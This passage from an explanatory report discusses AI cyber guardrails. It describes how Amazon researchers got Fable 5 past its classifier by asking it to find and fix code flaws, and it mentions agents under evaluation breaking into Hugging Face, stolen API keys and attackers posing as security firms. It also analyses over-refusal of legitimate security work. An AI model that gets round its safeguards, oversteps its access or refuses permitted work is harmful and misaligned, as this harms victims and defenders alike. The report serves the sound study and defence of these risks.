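A developer's policy also affects what counts as a failure. Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code and sometimes to demonstrate them. Anthropic doesn't count this against the guardrails, because it now allows every user to search source code for flaws. Some of the same output might have counted as a failure under the stricter rules that applied to Fable 5 at launch. A developer can therefore improve its score by permitting more, which may be reasonable but doesn't make the guardrails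 harder to get around.

These tests also mostly leave out account enforcement. A customer who sent 6,500 suspicious requests in 74 hours would probably lose the account well before finishing. In that respect, the published results may understate how hard a real attack would be, at least for someone who can't easily get new accounts.

The most reliable comparisons come from one tester running the same test on several models under the same rules. Anthropic did this when it revised its automated test for Fable 5.1. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, improved its checks for cheating and ran everything eight times per model. It also retested three older models, because their old scores were not comparable with the new ones. The 5.4% figure is therefore out of date even for Fable 5.

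### Why a good result doesn't last

A test covers one version of a model with one set of guardrails, and developers keep changing both. Developers have to rebuild some guardrails for each new model. The first stage of Anthropic's cyber classifier is a probe that reads the model's activations, which differ between models, so the company had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8 before the bug bounty could start. Training can also make a model less cautious. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts claims of permission it can't verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5 does, so a good test result for Opus 5's refusals wouldn't necessarily apply to the newer model.

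The tests go out of date for similar reasons. A set of single questions was a reasonable way to test a chatbot, but it covers very little of what an agent can do in a session of several hundred turns.

Programmers can often remove a flaw from ordinary software altogether, but retraining a classifier makes a known jailbreak less likely to work, and the new version may still miss some variants. Anthropic's repair for the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June blocks it "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That is a very good rate for a classifier, but the remaining cases may matter if an attacker can retry easily. A retrained classifier may also block more legitimate requests or miss something the old one caught, so each repair requires another round of testing.

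Regression testing replays known jailbreaks against each new version. It is quick and easy to automate, but it only covers attacks that somebody has already found. OpenAI therefore combines it with new rounds of automated red-teaming, using its latest attacker models.

Bug bounties bring in people with different ideas and can continue for as long as a model is in use. They work best when participants have some chance of being paid. Nobody broke Fable 5 in the private bounty, and Anthropic began paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested. Without hourly pay, participants could have tested less because the guardrails were harder to break.

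Rapid response teams deal with whatever the tests miss. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, attackers can use it until it is fixed, so the teams have to work quickly. They also have to work out which reports are real. Kovacs, of SecurityWeek, describes a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 that Anthropic disputed after examining the researcher's examples. The company concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous content past the guardrails.

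### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic may well have been right about that report, but it was judging its own product, and the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for defensive work. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

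The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same jailbreak works on. One that works on only a single software flaw scores zero.
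- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it because of a single very dangerous result, such as a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow and unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer can't fix the weakness soon. This discretion is necessary because a jailbreak can be extremely dangerous on one measure and score close to zero on the others, so the sum can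 understate the danger.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain and be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

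This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but oddly, a competitor's better model can lower the rating even if the developer's own guardrails haven't improved, as with Anthropic's rule on searching for flaws. A low rating means that blocking this particular model would do little to protect a target, not that the attack is harmless. A company that never fixed Log4Shell is still exposed to it.

Ratings can also rise without any change to the model. A confidential jailbreak scores zero for discoverability until someone leaks it, and then may get the full score the same day. For the scale to stay useful, an assessor would have to rescore old findings regularly, raising some ratings and lowering others.

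Anthropic already uses the scale in its safety claims. It reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a model that provides high uplift. Anthropic's claim is therefore weaker than saying that no universal jailbreak exists. A jailbreak that works on every prohibited cyber task could still fall below the critical level if specialists took two weeks to find it and kept it to themselves.

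## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, and what changed?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had barred the company from giving any foreign national access, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Officials acted after Amazon researchers got the model to do security work that its guardrails normally blocked. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier. In September, Anthropic began letting everyone use the model's successor for much of the same security work.

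### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer guardrails, was for a small group of Project Glasswing partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

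Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a bypass and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

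An Anthropic source says that at about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it didn't describe. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

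US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign residents of the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off everyone's access to the model. Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that evening that the order meant the model couldn't stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

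Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but the first talks ended on 16 June without a deal. On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Finding a flaw in order to fix it

Anthropic has described the bypass in general terms as a request to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that the model had written exploit code, but the company disclosed this on 30 June.

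A model can't fix a flaw without finding it. The request had a defensive purpose, and programmers make similar requests every day, but fulfilling it took an ability Anthropic was trying to restrict. Even the demonstration code has a defensive use, because a programmer may need to reproduce the original problem to check a repair.

Under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, fixing a simple flaw counts as benign, but finding one that other models would miss counts as high-risk. If someone asks the model to fix whatever is wrong with a program, nobody knows which category the request belongs in until the model has done the work. A rule based on stated intent would allow the request, and a rule based on content would have to predict what the model would find.

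Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that developers can't remove this ability without making a model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches. She doesn't think Amazon's technique counts as a bypass. That goes a little far, since Anthropic says it set the guardrails to block this behaviour as a precaution and that the technique got past them. This was a failure of the guardrails, though possibly not an important one.

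### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range of attacks, and that it gave attackers nothing new. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tested could produce the one demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Moussouris adds that the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers.

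The second argument is much better than the first. A narrow bypass can still be dangerous if the one thing it exposes is a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software. This bypass looks minor because weaker models did equally well.

Officials were more concerned about what the guardrails were holding back. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a more careful version of this argument. Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release publicly without guardrails, so if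 people could easily bypass them, the public version might be too dangerous as well.

Amazon's results show that the technique worked, but not how much it would help an attacker with a hard task, because Haiku 4.5 can also do the tasks Amazon tested. Mowshowitz proposes a better test, using real software with a flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but weaker models can't. Testers would compare how well people do using the technique on Fable 5 with how well others do using those weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

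### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he declined. Both sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before the order and that Anthropic kept the model available. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early on Friday, while Anthropic's sources describe a sudden demand in the afternoon with no details.

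Anthropic could hardly have fixed the problem that Friday, since it developed the new classifier over the following two weeks. Its choice was whether to take the model down while everyone examined the evidence. Mowshowitz thinks it should have taken the model down, even though he considers the government's case nonsense. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

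Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company said it had never promised perfect guardrails, and had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch successful ones through monitoring. To support that monitoring, it required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, which was unpopular with some customers.

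More than 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, SC Media reports. Security executive Alex Stamos wrote the letter, which was sent to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director on 14 June. The signatories argued that the technique only enabled secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability, and that models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do similar work. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

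The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model and need this kind of help. It's weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The claim that the models are "not uniquely good" also conflicts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the 111 the administration had approved, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had anything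 to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner wondered whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind it, according to CyberScoop.

### What remains undisclosed

Amazon hasn't published its report, and Moussouris believed in June that she was the only outside expert who had read it. Lutnick's letter cited legal powers but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Accounts of how the testing began also conflict. A White House official told Wired that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems, but an anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to test this one.

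On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, who had evaluated it, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked how the facts met the legal test, which concerns use by foreign military intelligence.

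Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the use of a model, not only the transfer of technology. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The government lifted the controls, which left the legal question open.

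The reasons for lifting them are also unclear. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). We therefore can't tell whether officials acted because of the new classifier, because of Anthropic's promises, or because they had come to see the original bypass as minor.

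### The new classifier and the 99% figure

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure measures how often the guardrails stop one known technique, not the share of all jailbreaks or attackers they stop. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind the figure or how much they varied, so it's hard to know how well the classifier would handle a less familiar version of the technique. The company adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and new guardrails and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That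 is broader support, although it comes through Anthropic.

The 99% figure also doesn't cover harmless requests. Anthropic hasn't published how often the new classifier wrongly blocks them, but it acknowledges that the classifier flags them more often during routine coding and debugging.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She had predicted this problem in June. She adds that most of the affected organisations will never qualify for Mythos, the less restricted version, so they can't use it to avoid the blocks.

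The repair may not have hindered attackers much. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, so a user might still get the same answer. The classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but nobody has publicly shown whether it would.

### What Anthropic promised the government

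Anthropic also made several commitments about future models:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its guardrails before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share its new guardrails for independent testing.
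- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this built on work already under way. Anthropic had collaborated with the government on testing for nearly two years, and both the government and the UK's AISI had tested Fable 5's guardrails before its release. More early testing might have found Amazon's bypass sooner, but it wouldn't have settled how serious the bypass was. Anthropic meant its draft severity scale for jailbreaks to help settle such questions, along with a round-the-clock team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

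### What Fable 5.1 allows

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a more permissive rule that lets every user ask it to look for flaws in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. It still blocks exploit development and searches for flaws in compiled binaries. According to the system card, it mistakenly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch in June, but more than Opus 5 does. The improvement over July's version is probably larger, because the new classifier had added more false alarms by then.

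This makes much of the June dispute obsolete. A classifier has little reason to block indirect ways of getting the model to find flaws in source code if users can simply ask it to. Anthropic now permits inputs that show a flaw is real but not working exploits, and it described the one demonstration in Amazon's report too generally to tell whether it would now be allowed.

The underlying model had not become less capable. In Anthropic's test of exploiting known Firefox flaws, it succeeded in 98.0% of attempts, up from 88.4% for its predecessor. Anthropic relaxed the rule because it judged that searching source code helps defenders more than attackers, as Moussouris and the open letter's signatories had essentially argued in June.

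### Should one bypass be enough to suspend a model?

A single narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to suspend a model. Every developer expects some bypasses to exist, so a rule that strict would leave no advanced model on the market. The government should have to show that the bypass gives attackers substantially more help than they can get elsewhere, but it may need to act before anyone has had time to measure this. A suspension of a few days could be reasonable if a credible tester reports that the guardrails on a very capable model have failed, provided that someone then makes the comparison and the suspension ends if the bypass gives attackers no meaningful extra help.

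The June order had no end date and also covered Mythos 5, although the complaint was about guardrails on Fable 5. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore lost a tool they were using to find and fix flaws. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could perhaps have taken a smaller step, such as sending all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days and leaving the rest of Fable 5 running.

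None of the parties was well placed to decide alone. Anthropic had a valuable product to protect and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while the administration was in a political and legal fight with the company. CAISI has the relevant expertise, but it is part of the department that issued the order, and the Center for AI Safety relays reports that officials had told CAISI shortly beforehand to stop publishing its evaluations. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and set out in law, so the disagreement is mainly about how the government should use this power.

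Such a process would need evidence that the developer can examine and respond to. Some of it might have to stay secret, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers, but officials could share it with the developer and independent testers. Anthropic says the government offered only a verbal description in June.

The order also affected other developers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime that officials deny exists and whose rules they appear to be improvising. He also reports that the government and the leading developers were discussing explicit voluntary cybersecurity standards, which would at least let companies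 know the requirements in advance.

Until developers know what the standard is, they have a strong incentive to block too much, because a publicised bypass could force them to withdraw the whole product, while an unnecessary refusal annoys customers. People who find bypasses may also be less willing to report them. Amazon told Anthropic about a weakness, as a responsible tester should, and a few days later its own engineers had lost access to the model, with some joking that their company had "snitched".

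## How can defenders get access without opening it to attackers?

Developers can give defenders access by verifying who they are and relaxing the guardrails only for people who pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. In principle, it lets them keep strict guardrails for everyone else while blocking far fewer legitimate security tasks. But an attacker can steal an approved account or qualify for one, and some defenders can't meet the requirements. There is also no public evidence yet that the approach reduces misuse.

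### What strict guardrails cost defenders

Claude Fable 5's classifiers have a wide safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get past them. Anthropic gives two reasons for this. A classifier misses fewer harmful requests if it triggers early. And when a jailbreak gets a little way past the classifier, it usually reaches only behaviour in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic knew that the false alarms would frustrate people, but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

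At launch, Anthropic said that fallback happened in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News points out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped real misuse, so it is an upper limit on total disruption but not a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate would be the share of harmless requests that Anthropic blocked. The under-5% figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as cybersecurity.

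For defenders, the bigger problem is that the 5% is an average over everyone. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, Anthropic could still truthfully report a rate below 5%. Independent tests of Fable 5 found refusals similarly concentrated in science. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures made little difference to the model's overall score but lowered its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

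Security researchers noticed immediately that the guardrails got in the way of legitimate work. The open letter that defended Anthropic in June called them a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). A reviewer for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, spent weeks testing Fable 5 with a colleague and thought it was excellent for work unrelated to security. Earlier models had the same problem. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how the guardrails blocked the author's request in April for Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code.

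A block can be much more serious during an emergency. This year, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, Hugging Face's staff needed a model to analyse the agents' commands and code. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that the guardrails on commercial models blocked these requests, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and finished days of work in hours. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that every refusal takes time that defenders can't get back.

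OpenAI expected similar complaints about Astra. Before the launch, it warned that the guardrails would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt long-running tasks or tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

These accounts show that over-refusal is a real problem, but they don't show how common it is, because people who are blocked are much more likely to write about it than people who aren't. Anthropic also hasn't published a false-positive rate for security work on Fable 5.

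### Why stricter classifiers block so many honest requests

If attackers are rare, most of the people blocked by even a good classifier will be honest. In an example with invented figures, a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and can choose between two classifiers.

| Classifier | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of all blocks that stop an attacker |
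|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

The strict classifier stops 40 more malicious requests, but it also blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each extra malicious request it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those 40 requests would have led to. The extra blocking may be reasonable if one of them would have shut down a hospital, but if they asked for something a free scanning tool can do, the developer has annoyed tens of thousands of customers for almost no benefit. Fallback also reduces the harm done by blocking legitimate requests.

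The wrongful blocks mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack, and many of them can prove who they are. Suppose that security professionals who could pass an identity check send 40,000 of the 49,950 legitimate requests that the strict classifier blocks. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 malicious requests come from people who pass the same check by using a stolen account or a false application. If the developer exempts everyone who passes, the strict classifier wrongly blocks only 9,950 requests and stops 970 malicious ones, which is 99% of the remaining 980. Both figures are slightly better than the lenient classifier's.

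This advantage disappears if attackers get through the check a little more often. If 40 malicious requests come from verified accounts instead of 20, the strict classifier stops about 950, the same number as the lenient one. Each of those 40 requests could also do more harm than a typical one, because verified users can get help with more dangerous work. Developers therefore need a check that is hard to pass dishonestly, and they still need some limits on what verified users can do.

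### OpenAI's three levels

Tiered access gives verified users capabilities that are blocked for the general public. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels in the company's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. At the time, most people used GPT-5.5 with its standard guardrails. Approved defenders used the same model with fewer classifier blocks, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be more capable.

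OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a published software flaw. The standard model declined to write an exploit for it. For an approved defender, the model wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but wouldn't use it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber would use the exploit against a live target. OpenAI said guardrails would still block approved defenders from malicious activity, such as stealing passwords, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

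In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. It replaced the two approved levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. These were OpenAI's terms at the end of November:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
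| Intended work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard guardrails | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails | Fewer refusals |
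| Specialised cyber models | No access | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

As the table shows, defenders have less access to Astra than OpenAI first suggested. On 1 September, OpenAI said a small group of testers would get Astra for advanced security work and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Three months later, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation has Red approval, and they don't get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so both Astra models are as restricted for them as for any other customer.

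According to OpenAI, individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key (a small physical device that proves they are the person signing in). Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI also considers the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and it says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

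Approval doesn't change how the model behaves until an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, users also have to switch it on themselves. Someone who does both security work and web design can therefore keep the standard guardrails for the web design. This is a sensible precaution, since web design doesn't require the extra access and an agent with fewer restrictions could do more damage if something went wrong.

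### From Project Glasswing to Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the launch partners listed in *Project Glasswing* (2026), including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It added about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but until October the program only reduced the blocks on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

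On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the program into three tiers, each of which includes Mythos models. Members of Project Glasswing move into the top one. Anthropic's terms at the start of December were as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations that do offensive testing | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or bank transfer networks |
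| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic also prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage to the physical world.

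In the spring, only a few dozen organisations could use any Mythos model. Now an individual researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the most capable one, for defensive work. Anthropic controls the risk mainly by adjusting what the guardrails allow in each tier, whereas OpenAI also limits reduced refusals on its newest models to users in its highest tier.

Applicants for Red Team Access must supply evidence that Anthropic can check. A penetration testing firm needs one such piece of evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without this can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has published information about its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has evidence of recent client work.

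These documents are far harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat window. The GTG-1002 operators simply claimed to work for legitimate security firms. To get Red Team Access with the same lie, they would have had to set up a convincing firm a year in advance or take over a real one. An intelligence service could do that, but most of the criminals whose records Cisco Talos examined probably wouldn't bother.

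### What verification can't tell a developer

Verification shows who holds an account and roughly what they do for a living, but not what each request is for. An approved tester can use an agent to attack a company that never hired them, and the requests will look much like those from their authorised work.

Some security researchers are also criminals. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. According to Anthropic, one attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker had a record of reporting flaws responsibly, which is the kind of evidence used to verify defenders.

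Attackers can also use access that was approved for somebody else. The same affiliates stole API keys for AI services during several of their break-ins. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's account, so anyone who copies it can use the account. The attackers used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and in that time they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. Anthropic doesn't say that the key came with verified access, so this may not have been a failure of tiered access. But if it did, the attackers would have got the extra capabilities without passing any check.

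Anthropic now requires defenders to replace their Defense Access keys at least every seven days, which would have cut those three weeks to one at most, unless the attackers could also steal each new key. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends temporary credentials instead. Anthropic also requires sign-in methods that can't be defeated by tricking someone into entering a code on a fake website. OpenAI's hardware keys serve the same purpose.

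None of this fully protects an approved user whose computer is already infected, because an attacker may be able to send requests after the user has signed in. Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to use computers that their organisation controls. Applicants for Specialized Access must also have malware protection on those computers. Anthropic doesn't list either requirement for Defense Access, the tier that individuals and small teams will mostly use.

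Resale is harder to prevent because the approved user cooperates. Someone can pass every check honestly and then sell access or run other people's requests for a fee. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users make it harder to add buyers openly, but they don't stop one approved person from submitting requests for many others.

A blanket ban on serving other people would also exclude security firms, which work for clients, so Anthropic approves each service separately. In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, because the firm would then be giving access to people Anthropic has never checked.

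Developers need monitoring to catch approved users who break these rules. Anthropic requires data retention by default in all three tiers and keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. Verification makes this monitoring more useful because it ties a history of requests to a known person or organisation. It also gives honest users recognisable accounts, which make split attacks easier to stop, according to Sun and colleagues' theorem.

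### Defenders who don't qualify

Defenders with the fewest resources are the most likely to miss out. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, but not for the higher tiers, because neither company accepts individuals there. Independent penetration testers have the same problem, even though those tiers are meant for the work they do. A new testing firm may have to wait a year unless it has one of the stronger proofs, such as an accreditation.

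Foreign defenders face additional obstacles. Anthropic considers the laws of the country an applicant operates in, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a government could order a local company to share its account, but they can also count against a hospital's security team, which can't change its country's laws and whose patients need protection as much as anyone's. Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access together with the US government, so another country's power company may need US approval to test its own grid with that tier's tools.

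Some foreign organisations do get access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those added in June. But both are large and well connected, so their admission is little evidence that a small company in Nairobi or Jakarta could get access.

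Both developers are spending money on this problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, starting in the United States. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Subsidies make access more affordable, but they don't help people who can't qualify for it.

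The wait for approval can also exclude defenders. In May, a security researcher whose work Claude had blocked in the morning applied for verification and was approved by the afternoon, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Anthropic's current two-day target for Defense Access is also quick by most standards, but long for a company with an intruder in its network. Security teams therefore need to apply before an emergency, and the smallest teams are probably the least likely to know this.

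Selective access also raises the question of who should grant it. Axios describes it as a new source of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help determine which defenders can use the best tools. A security vendor with access to a Mythos model could build products that its competitors can't match. AI companies also make money from the access they grant, which gives them a reason to favour large customers, though I know of no published case of this.

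An independent body could reduce this conflict of interest by checking applicants on behalf of several developers. Defenders would have to prove their credentials only once, and a person one developer had banned couldn't simply apply to the next. But a mistaken rejection would shut a defender out at every participating developer, so the body would need a good appeals process.

### Giving people the results but not the model

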